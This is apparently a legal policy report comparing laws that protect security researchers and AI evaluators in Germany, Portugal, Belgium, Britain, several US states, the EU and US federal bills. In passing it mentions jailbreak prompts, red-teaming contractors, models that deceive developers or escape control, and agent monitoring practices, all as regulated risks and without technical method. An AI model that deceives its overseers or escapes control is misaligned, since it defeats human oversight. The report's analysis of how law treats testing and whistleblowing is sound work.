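In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) proposed the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*, which would have added a paragraph to section 202a of the criminal code stating when access is "not unauthorised". Under the draft, the person must intend to find a security flaw and to tell someone who can get it fixed: whoever is responsible for the system, its operator, the software's maker, or the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency. The access must also be necessary to establish the flaw.

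The draft paragraph would have protected companies and hobbyists as well as academics, and it would not have required the owner's consent. The ministry reasoned that the rights over a modern system are often so complicated that a tester can't easily identify everyone whose consent is needed. The draft set no deadline or fixed route for reporting a flaw, but it would not have protected a tester who intended only to publish it. The same protection would have applied to intercepting and altering data, though not to sabotage. In exchange, the draft would have raised the maximum sentence to five years for serious cases, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

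The ministry accepted that someone who found a flaw in good faith and then decided to exploit it could no longer be guilty under section 202a, but said that data protection and trade secret law would usually still apply. It also thought judges would seldom believe that someone who went on to sell the data had meant well. This addresses the worry that thieves will pose as researchers, because the court would infer intention from the facts, including what the person did afterwards, and would not have to take anyone's word for it.

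The proposal was an exclusion from the offence rather than an affirmative defence, but it would not have prevented every investigation. Because the exclusion depended on intention, police could still have suspected a crime and searched a home to find out. heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that critics considered the draft insufficient for this reason. The programmer in the Modern Solution case might also have struggled to rely on the exclusion. He said he was looking for an ordinary software fault, so he may not have intended to find a security flaw when he first connected to the database.

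*Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the German Informatics Society, proposes making intent to harm part of the offence. This would protect people who make accidental finds, and prosecutors would need some sign of malice before they had a case. Austria already requires a specific intention, such as spying or using the data, according to the ministry. The drawback is that prosecutors would also have to prove a motive against real intruders, including those caught before they had done anything with what they found.

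The two proposals also differ on hacking tools. The ministry left the tools offence alone because the Constitutional Court had held in 2009 that it depends on the person's purpose, not on what the software could be used for. heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* accepts that this may be legally correct but calls for the text to make it clearer. Petersen and colleagues would narrow or abolish the offence. The Modern Solution trial gives them some support, because fifteen years after the court's ruling a prosecutor there treated the programmer's possession of a decompiler as a sign of dishonest intent.

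The coalition government collapsed within days of the draft, and parliament never passed it. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research, but in late August 2026 Rudl described that promise as still only a vague declaration of intent. The reform has broad support. Claudia Plattner, the head of the BSI, has said that people who report flaws deserve thanks, not prosecution. Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«* reports that the car industry's association wants the reform resumed quickly. Carmakers have to test their vehicles' security, but Petersen and colleagues explain that each vehicle contains components from many suppliers, all of whom would have to consent to the testing.

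One reason for the delay may be that the problem looks small in official figures. Police recorded 13,206 cases of data espionage, interception and related offences in 2022, but courts convicted only 43 people under section 202a that year. The ministry knew of fewer than ten proceedings against researchers, and only from press reports. The effect on people who are never taken to court is harder to measure. Petersen and colleagues say that many volunteers now report flaws through the BSI or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, instead of contacting the company, which overloads both organisations.

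### Portugal and Belgium, condition by condition

Petersen and colleagues count seven European countries that expressly allow ethical hacking and two more that do not prosecute it in certain circumstances. They consider Poland's law the most liberal because it exempts people who act exclusively to secure a system. But its article on unauthorised access also requires them to notify the system's operator promptly and cause no harm.

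Portugal added Article 8-A to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025. The article exempts researchers from punishment for illegal access and illegal interception if they meet every condition on a list. Belgium first protected researchers in February 2023 by amending its network security law. A new law replaced that one in October 2024 and set stricter deadlines. The table compares the two current laws with the German draft.

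| Question | Germany, 2024 draft (not enacted) | Portugal, Article 8-A | Belgium, Article 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Anyone who intends to find and report a flaw | Anyone who acts only to find flaws and improve security, and seeks no gain beyond normal professional pay | Any person or organisation without intent to defraud or harm |
| Must the owner consent? | No | No | No, except for certain sensitive bodies such as intelligence services |
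| Which methods are barred? | Anything unnecessary to establish the flaw; sabotage | Denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, phishing, password theft, malware, and deliberately altering or deleting data | Anything beyond what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw |
| Who must receive the report, and when? | The system's operator, the software's maker or the BSI; no deadline | The owner, any data controller concerned and the national cybersecurity centre, immediately | The owner and the national cybersecurity centre: a short notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72 |
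| Is publication allowed? | Yes, but not as the only aim | No timetable for it; the data itself stays confidential | Only with the centre's agreement |
| What happens to the data? | No special rule; other laws apply | Confidential, and deleted within 10 days of the fix | The researcher may take only what the proof requires |

The most important similarity between the two enacted laws is that neither normally requires the owner's consent. In the 2017 experiment, most researchers who asked companies for permission did not get it, so a protection that depended on consent would cover few independent tests. Both laws give researchers duties toward the owner and the state instead of giving the owner control over the testing.

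Portugal's list of barred methods gives researchers more certainty than a general test of proportionality, because they can check each step of a project against the list beforehand. But a list can also exclude useful work. Many break-ins begin with a deceptive email to an employee, so a security test without social engineering leaves out one of the most common routes in. The Portuguese legislature had a good reason to bar social engineering, since the people deceived have not agreed to be test subjects. How the ban applies to AI is less clear. A jailbreak prompt that gets a chatbot to play a role closely resembles social engineering, but it deceives no human, and a court would probably read the ban as protecting people.

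The Portuguese rule on money is also open to argument. A salaried researcher keeps her protection, and a person who demands payment for silence plainly loses it. It is less clear whether the rule protects a freelancer who hopes a discovery will bring in clients. The rule is at least more realistic than one requiring purely selfless motives.

Belgium's strictest condition is that researchers may publish a flaw only if the cybersecurity centre agrees. This keeps details of an open flaw away from criminals and leaves the decision to an official with no stake in the company's reputation. But it also limits researchers' use of the prospect of publication, which they have traditionally relied on to make slow companies act. The programmer in the Modern Solution case would probably have lost Belgian protection under this condition, because he went to a blogger. Under the Portuguese article, he would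 have run into difficulty earlier, because he was fixing a client's software and not acting solely to find flaws. He might also have had to explain why reading a password from a file was not password theft.

Short deadlines suit flaws that a researcher can see at once, such as a database left open, better than they suit AI evaluation. An evaluator who suspects that a model treats applicants differently by race may need thousands of prompts to tell whether the pattern is real, and it would be hard to say exactly when she discovered it.

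These laws protect the search for security vulnerabilities, so they may not cover a researcher who tests an AI model for bias or dangerous advice. The American copyright exemption and the Justice Department's charging policy leave the same gap. The laws also deal mainly with criminal liability, so an AI developer could still close the researcher's account. If she works in Lisbon and tests a model on servers in California, Portuguese law gives her a defense in Portugal but doesn't protect her from prosecution in the United States.

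There is little evidence yet of how well these laws work. Portugal's is too recent to have much of a record. People do send reports to Belgium's cybersecurity centre, which thanks them in a public "Hall of Fame", but the BSI keeps a similar list in Germany, where reporters have no such protection. Belgium's list therefore doesn't show how many of those people would have stayed silent without the law.

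### Britain's promised defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, and it has no public interest defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, under the Act. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, suspected that the site was fraudulent, and run a quick test on it. The judge accepted that Cuthbert had meant no harm and expressed regret at convicting him, but fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs.

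Campaigners in the security industry want a defence based on whether the benefits of an act outweighed the harm, and whether the person took reasonable steps to limit the risk, acted in good faith and was competent. Members of the House of Lords tried to add a simpler version to a data bill in 2024 and 2025. The accused would have had to prove that the access was necessary to detect or prevent crime, or was justified in the public interest. The government opposed it, arguing that it could give cybercriminals a loophole.

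In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet "certain safeguards". He did not publish a text, so he left open who would qualify, which methods the law would bar, whom researchers would have to tell and how fast, whether they could publish, and what they would have to do with the data. The defence was still a ministerial promise at the end of 2025, and researchers in Britain can rely on it only if Parliament has since enacted it.

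The competence test would reassure system owners, because clumsy probing can bring down a hospital's network, but it could also leave capable people unprotected. Courts would need a way to measure competence, and professional certificates are the obvious one. Many people who find flaws have none, and some, like Renaud, do not work in security.

### Testing for images that nobody may make

All these laws were written as if only the testing method could be illegal, but in some AI tests the result is illegal too. For example, a developer may want to know whether an image model can produce sexual images of children. The direct way to find out is to ask the model for one, but if its safeguards fail, the tester has committed a serious crime.

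In England and Wales, the law on indecent images of children covers realistic computer-generated images as well as photographs. A person accused of possessing an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason. That defence does not apply to making one, and courts have held that even downloading a picture counts as making it. Prosecutors would have an easier case against someone who generated an image with an AI model. A narrow exception covers people who make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but routine tests of a commercial model probably would not qualify.

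In November 2025, the British government proposed a way around this in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise particular organisations to test models, and those testers would not commit an offence by producing illegal images within the terms of their permission. The government said these organisations could include AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online and gets them removed. The permission would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. A group of experts was to help design safeguards for storing the material, preventing leaks and protecting the testers' wellbeing.

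The foundation recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Without lawful testing, a developer would often not learn that its model could produce such images until someone had used it to do so.

The bill was before the House of Lords when the government announced the measure. Even after enactment, a tester would be covered only once ministers had set the conditions and authorised that tester. The measure permits testing but does not require it. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the measure but wanted developers to have a duty to test.

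The United States has no equivalent route in federal law. Federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child, and a separate statute covers obscene drawings and other depictions. An affirmative defence to possession applies only to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and it does not cover production. A systematic test involves hundreds of attempts, so it could exceed that limit within minutes. The Justice Department's charging policy doesn't help, because it concerns only the anti-hacking statute.

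The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Constitution protects some wholly invented images, so not everything a model produces would be illegal. But a tester can't know beforehand whether an image will be legal, and a model trained on photographs of real children may reproduce a recognisable face. American testers can avoid the risk by checking separately whether a model can depict adult sexual content and whether it can depict children, and treating a model that can do both as dangerous. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't test whether the filter meant to stop the combination works.

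### An open defence or a list of approved testers

Portugal and Belgium protect people who meet published conditions, without requiring prior approval. Britain's image-testing measure protects only people ministers have chosen. The choice between these approaches depends mainly on how much harm a dishonest or careless tester could do before anyone checked.

The case for requiring prior approval is very strong for abuse images. If the law instead offered a defence without approval, anyone found with such images could claim to be a tester, and the police would have to disprove it. Even an honest tester might store the images badly, and a leak could not be undone. Approval lets the state inspect the storage, limit how many images a tester makes and require that they be destroyed. Testers also know before they start that their work is lawful. A Portuguese researcher, by contrast, may believe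 she has met all the legal conditions, but only a prosecutor or a court can confirm it, and only afterwards.

Requiring approval in advance makes testers less independent. A body that needs a minister's permission to keep working has a reason to avoid embarrassing the government, and one that also needs a developer's cooperation has a reason to be gentle with the developer. If most of the approved testers are AI companies, they will mainly be checking their own products. A short list of testers also means fewer ideas. The reporter in Missouri and the freelancer in the Modern Solution case found security flaws without looking for them, so no scheme would have approved them in advance.

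An open defence keeps those people within the law and makes it harder for anyone to choose who the critics are. It relies on conditions instead of vetting, which is reasonable if breaking them causes limited harm. Using a jailbreak prompt to obtain a racist joke endangers nobody, but obtaining working instructions for a pathogen might. The argument for requiring approval is stronger in that case, although possessing the text may not be a crime.

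Belgium's law combines both approaches. Anyone may look for flaws in an ordinary company's systems without asking, but a researcher who wants to examine an intelligence service's systems needs its written agreement first. A law on AI testing could similarly require permission only for tests that try to produce the few outputs that are illegal or extremely dangerous in themselves. Officials or developers might gradually extend that requirement to other outputs, so the statute would have to name the ones it covers and let rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the minister who turned them down.

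## Frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026: what they say about evaluators and whistleblowers

Four American states, California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, have enacted laws on frontier models since September 2025. These laws put duties on developers and mention outside testers only in passing, whereas Portugal and Belgium wrote their laws for people who test other people's systems. New York, Illinois and Connecticut borrowed so much of California's wording that a gap in one state's law often appears in the others.

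### Which companies and which dangers

In all four states, a frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders often can't tell which companies qualify, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. California's technology department must recommend updates to these definitions every year from January 2027, and must consider whether people outside a company can verify that it qualifies.

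The laws are about "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Connecticut's definition leaves out escaping control. None of the definitions cover a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants, so the laws do little for evaluators who test for bias.

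California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce these risks. Connecticut's law only protects whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The amended act does not include the ban.

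The table summarises the enacted texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 |
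|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it take effect? | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | October 1, 2026 |
| Must outsiders audit the company? | No | No | Yes, every year | No |
| Who may report a catastrophic danger? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The Act has no whistleblower section | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees responsible for similar risks |
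| Who may receive that report? | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Not addressed | The same people as in California, and the state emergency agency | Not specified |
| What may the company redact from its published documents? | Trade secrets, and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same categories as California | The same categories as California, including in the audit report | No publication duty |
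| What follows retaliation? | The employee can sue, with help on proof, injunctions and legal fees | Remedies under general state law | Remedies under the state's Whistleblower Act | A penalty of up to $1,000, which only the Attorney General can seek |

### What the laws expect of outside evaluators

California and New York laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, developers must also state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Neither law requires developers to use such evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that it used none.

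Two definitions remove obstacles to early testing. Giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a company can let outsiders test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. When a model deceives its developer, the incident is reportable only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Testers can therefore provoke deception without triggering a report to the state, but the state may never learn what they found unless it appears in the company's published summary.

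Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls the first duty of its kind. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can restrict auditors' notes and copies, bind them to confidentiality, and require them to read documents on its premises. These terms resemble the protective order for Sequoia's voting machines, but an Illinois auditor won't need a lawsuit to get access.

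The audit covers compliance with the law's transparency duties, including whether the company has followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model. A company whose framework promises very little could therefore get a clean report on a dangerous model, although the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. In California and New York, these laws give outsiders no right to check whether a redaction was necessary. In Illinois the auditor can check, but may be unable to tell anyone. The Attorney General's right to see the report is also "subject to the redactions". However, another section exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently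 expected officials to obtain some.

The Act's whistleblower section covers only employees, so an outside auditor who believes a redaction hides a violation has no express right under the Act to say so. The federal trade secret immunity could still protect a confidential report to the Attorney General, as it protected Michael Pircio, who also worked for an outside firm.

The laws give less to people without any contract. California, New York and Illinois all let members of the public report a critical safety incident to a state office, but the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A new jailbreak prompt would rarely qualify as a critical safety incident, because the term generally requires actual harm, or deception by a model outside a test.

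### Which warnings the laws protect

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco believes her company's unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen. SB 53 protects her if she reports this to the Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager. But she must be a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and she must have reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic.

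LawAI notes that nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. The theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so the definition might include everyone in information security, but a court might limit it to a few people on a safety team. It excludes contractors, whom developers often use for red-teaming, and the firms that supply evaluations.

The engineer also has to estimate how many people might be hurt. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. Hundreds of deaths might also fall short if they happened separately, because the law requires a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs, however large, doesn't count as one the model commits without oversight. These limits make some sense for a law aimed at the worst outcomes, but they suit a regulator better than an employee who has to decide quickly whether she can safely speak.

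Reporting a violation is easier, because any employee, whatever her job, can report a suspected breach of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. None of the four state laws forbids the release of a dangerous model. But a large developer breaks the law in California, and in New York and Illinois once their duties apply, if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it.

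This partly fills the gap in the federal trade secret immunity, which covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If the engineer's company had promised in its framework not to release a model with that ability until certain safeguards worked, releasing it early would be a suspected violation, and the immunity could cover her confidential report to an official. Without such a promise, she would again have to estimate how many deaths the model might cause. A company can reduce what its staff may safely report by promising less, though the law makes the framework public, so a vague one would invite criticism.

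California's remedies are the strongest of the four. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. She can also recover her legal fees if she wins. LawAI objects that the state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, is far too small to deter a company with $500 million in revenue. Court orders and the employee's own lawsuit probably deter companies more than the fine does.

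SB 53 also bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from filing these reports. A company could no longer lawfully block such a report with a consent requirement like the one whistleblowers alleged at OpenAI in 2024. But it can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop the employee from telling a newspaper.

The section on internal reports sets mismatched standards. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for employees who believe "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with "reasonable cause" for that belief. LawAI observes that the section might therefore not protect an employee who used the channel properly but lost her anonymity.

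MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. This omission is less serious than it looks because, according to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and serious dangers to public health, even if no law is broken and only one person is at risk. A red-teaming contractor in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California.

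Illinois shows the same pattern. Its AI Act copies California's narrow list of covered employees and creates no private right of action. But the same legislation amended the state's Whistleblower Act, which lets employees sue and protects any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a "substantial and specific danger", with no minimum number of deaths. The amendment added a paragraph that forbids retaliation for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI Act. The Whistleblower Act's three general paragraphs each specify who must receive a report, but the new one doesn't, so an employee could argue that it protects her if she goes to a journalist. The paragraph doesn't take effect until January 2027, so no court has considered this argument.

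The Illinois text also appears to have a drafting mistake. It exempts whistleblowers' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower section is Section 20, and Section 30 is about something else. A court would probably correct for this, but until one does, an employee can't be entirely sure that her report is exempt.

Connecticut's wording is the weakest. It forbids a developer to have a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" under which managers may punish an employee who reports a catastrophic risk, but it does not directly forbid the punishment itself. On a literal reading, a manager who fired such an employee without any such policy might not break this section. The state's general whistleblower law may still protect the employee if she reported a violation to a public body. Connecticut's Attorney General can seek an injunction as well as the $1,000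 penalty, which would probably worry a company less.

### Europe's broader protection and its limits

The European Union's AI Act also regulates developers, but it gives officials more power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, require changes, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Only outsiders the Commission chooses get this right of access, which doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

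*Article 87, EU AI Act* (2024) applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, protection against retaliation would not automatically cover such reports until August 2, 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

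The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and suppliers, as AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out in its guide to the AI Office's channel. A red-teaming contractor whom SB 53 leaves out could therefore qualify in Europe. The directive also protects people who go public after officials fail to act in time, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Whistleblowers are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The 2024 "right to warn" letter called for similar protections, but the directive applies only to reports of a breach of law.

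AIWI says the protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law, which narrows it in practice because many of the people who build frontier models work in California. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaint tool open to any person or organisation, so an independent researcher who finds a problem through her own account can use it. But filing a complaint does not by itself protect her from a lawsuit or a ban.

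The EU's most specific commitment on external evaluators is in a voluntary document, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers could come to use the second exception routinely, because few organisations can do this work and the developer judges who is qualified.

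Signatories to the chapter also agree to give selected outside evaluators free access to the model after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing it or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

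This resembles the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it has more force than a company's own policy because a regulator monitors it. But it protects only evaluators the company has selected under its published criteria, so Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, would have had to apply first to be covered.

### How a law with no offence could still deter researchers

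disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states, including the four that had become law. None creates an offence or any liability for researchers, but none gives them a safe harbour.

The review argues that the laws could nevertheless hinder research through the developers. For example, a security consultant might ask a chatbot to interpret a scan of a client's network. The client has given permission, but the model has only the request, which an attacker might also make. The developer has published a framework for reducing the risk of cyberattacks, and in California it faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it does not follow that framework. It would lose very little by refusing the consultant and could lose a great deal by helping an attacker, so it has one more reason to refuse or to suspend the account.

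Disclose.io stresses that this is an inference about how companies will behave. No statute requires them to behave that way. Disclose.io accepts that no ordinary security test could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but argues that companies apply their safeguards to any ability that could in theory reach that threshold, long before anyone does harm with it. That is plausible, because a filter has to allow or block a request before anyone knows what will come of it.

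The timing gives the theory little support so far. Disclose.io acknowledges that developers refused requests for help with hacking before any of these bills existed. Longpre and colleagues had documented suspensions by early 2024. In September 2024, a year before California acted, OpenAI threatened users who probed o1's reasoning. The duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid excessive refusals, because security firms are paying customers.

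Researchers could get better evidence by sending the same set of authorised security tasks to models released before and after January 2026, and by comparing developers that SB 53 covers with smaller ones. Suspension notices that cited the law would also help. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison or any such notices. The laws may make already cautious companies slightly more cautious, but current evidence does not justify blaming the laws for the refusals researchers meet today.

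If the effect is real, it should be stronger for biology than for hacking. California, New York and Illinois treat a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a person typing questions into a chatbot is directing it. They set no such condition for weapons, where expert-level help is enough even if a human asked for all of it. An evaluator who checks whether a model will explain how to enhance a virus is therefore asking for help that the developer has a duty to guard against.

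Another sentence in New York's Act might worry evaluators. It says that nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. If a criminal used a jailbreak prompt from a published paper, the developer could blame the paper's author. The sentence creates no liability, and a developer could make this argument without it, but a cautious university lawyer would still notice the sentence.

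The same Act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models. This helps a university that trains its own large model, but not a professor who tests a company's model, because the Act doesn't regulate her anyway.

### "Assisted by" and "without authorization"

The more broadly a law defines the risks developers must guard against, the more innocent work can resemble them. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in 2025, has one of the broadest definitions. The Carnegie Endowment says the bill combines transparency duties and whistleblower protections with third-party audits, which would help outside scrutiny. But its list of critical risks includes "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", as disclose.io quotes it. The harm must exceed 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion.

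"Assisted by" covers almost any use. A chatbot that tidied up one script for an attacker assisted the attack. The bill's description of what the developer must plan for makes no exception for people who had permission to enter the system, so it does not distinguish the consultant's work from a criminal's. The definition of deployment in Michigan's bill does exclude giving someone a model to evaluate, but as disclose.io notes, that helps with testing the model itself, not with using it to test something else.

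Lightner's wording has a reasonable purpose, because most criminals who use AI will direct it themselves, and a law limited to autonomous attacks would not cover them. LawAI criticises California for that omission. A drafter who wants to cover human attackers therefore needs another way to exclude honest testers.

Connecticut defines a cyberattack as accessing a computer, network or stored information "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. A penetration test that stays within its agreed scope is therefore not a cyberattack. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other drafters, but notes that it is only a definition and does not prohibit a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

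However, the definition applies only within Connecticut's whistleblower section, which doesn't require developers to reduce any risk. At present, it determines which warnings an employee may safely give. It would affect how developers treat testers only if another state put it into a law that requires developers to mitigate risks.

It would also bring the uncertainty of the CFAA into the new law. Connecticut's law does not specify who gives authorisation or whether terms of service can withhold it. An auditor who studies a hiring website without the owner's consent may lack authorisation in the same disputed sense as Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson did. The impairment requirement protects her better, because reading pages and recording what they show damages nothing. But for the same reason, an attacker who silently copied a hospital's patient records would not have committed a "cyberattack"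 in Connecticut, although the copying might count as theft.

### Proposals to make users liable

Congress has considered many AI bills and passed very few. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of the main bills, listed only one enacted statute, on sexual images published without consent. The proposals matter to evaluators because some would apply to users as well as developers. One way to test each proposal is to ask how it would affect a researcher who sends a model 10,000 adversarial prompts from her own account.

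The Senate proposal could affect the researcher most, but it is also the least defined. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The researcher is a user, so her liability would depend on how the law defined "misuse". Her prompts would not qualify if misuse required damage to somebody else's computer, but each successful prompt could be an offence if misuse included getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid.

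The CFAA fits runaway agents badly, and Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill on "AI agent operators" is aimed more closely at them. The bill would probably not apply to someone who only typed prompts into a chatbot, but it could apply to an evaluator who gives an agent tools and watches what it attempts, particularly if she could be liable without having been careless.

Following official guidance could help such an evaluator show that she was careful. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on October 16 three federal bodies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents, including limiting an agent's access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of its reach. A small institute that followed these practices would be better able to defend itself against a charge of recklessness, but it would have to pay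 to implement them.

### Sharing information about suspicious users

Developers want to warn each other about attackers and distillation, but competition law makes them nervous about doing so. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption that would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith and exclusively for security purposes (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The exemption would be an affirmative defence.

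One of the listed risks is that a model is vulnerable to unauthorised "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". The querying must also either create a substantial risk of a serious harm, such as help with a weapon, or benefit a hostile country such as China. This clause should not cover the researcher. Her 10,000 prompts are systematic, and the developer's terms may make them unauthorised, but she designed them to find faults, not to copy the model.

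She is less safe under the clause beside it, which covers unauthorised "access to or use of artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention purpose. If her prompts produced real instructions for a weapon, a company could argue that her unauthorised use created a substantial risk. The amendment would then let the company share her name, payment details and prompts with its competitors, though it would not make her work an offence. If one developer suspended her, all the others could do the same, which could end a project that compares several companies' models.

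The amendment says that its information-sharing rule does not permit boycotts, which would give the researcher an argument if the companies agreed to exclude her. But each company could still read the shared file and close her account on its own. The ban on boycotts also does not apply to a second exemption, which would let companies agree to delay or limit the "testing, or evaluation of artificial intelligence" if they gave the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission written notice. This exemption is probably meant to let them pause dangerous experiments together, which is sensible after the escapes of 2026. Read literally, it would also let them agree to limit tests by outsiders, and the notice would be exempt from public records requests. The two agencies could ask a court to stop an unreasonably anticompetitive agreement, but the researcher might never learn that the agreement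 existed.

### Federal protection for insiders and registered evaluators

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would regulate employers but not the researcher's prompts. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security failures, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Whistleblowers could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and an employer couldn't make them sign away these rights. The bill would cover red-teaming contractors in California, whom SB 53 leaves unprotected, but not an academic with no contract. It appears to remain a proposal.

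Anthropic suggested a larger role for outside evaluators in a confidential draft bill that it circulated in Congress in October 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and would have to report imminent risks within 72 hours. This would go further than the Illinois audit because evaluators would examine the models themselves. Commerce could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable, imminent and about as large as those SB 53 calls catastrophic.

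Safety advocates called the draft weaker than a bipartisan rival, the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds and update the section overriding state laws. As drafted, that section would have displaced SB 53. California's whistleblower protections are in a separate chapter of the state's Labor Code, so whether the section would have displaced them too depends on its wording.

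Registration would give officials a list of people to trust and give those people a legal reason to be inside the company. The researcher with her own account would gain nothing unless she registered. A developer might even cite the list as a reason to refuse everyone else.

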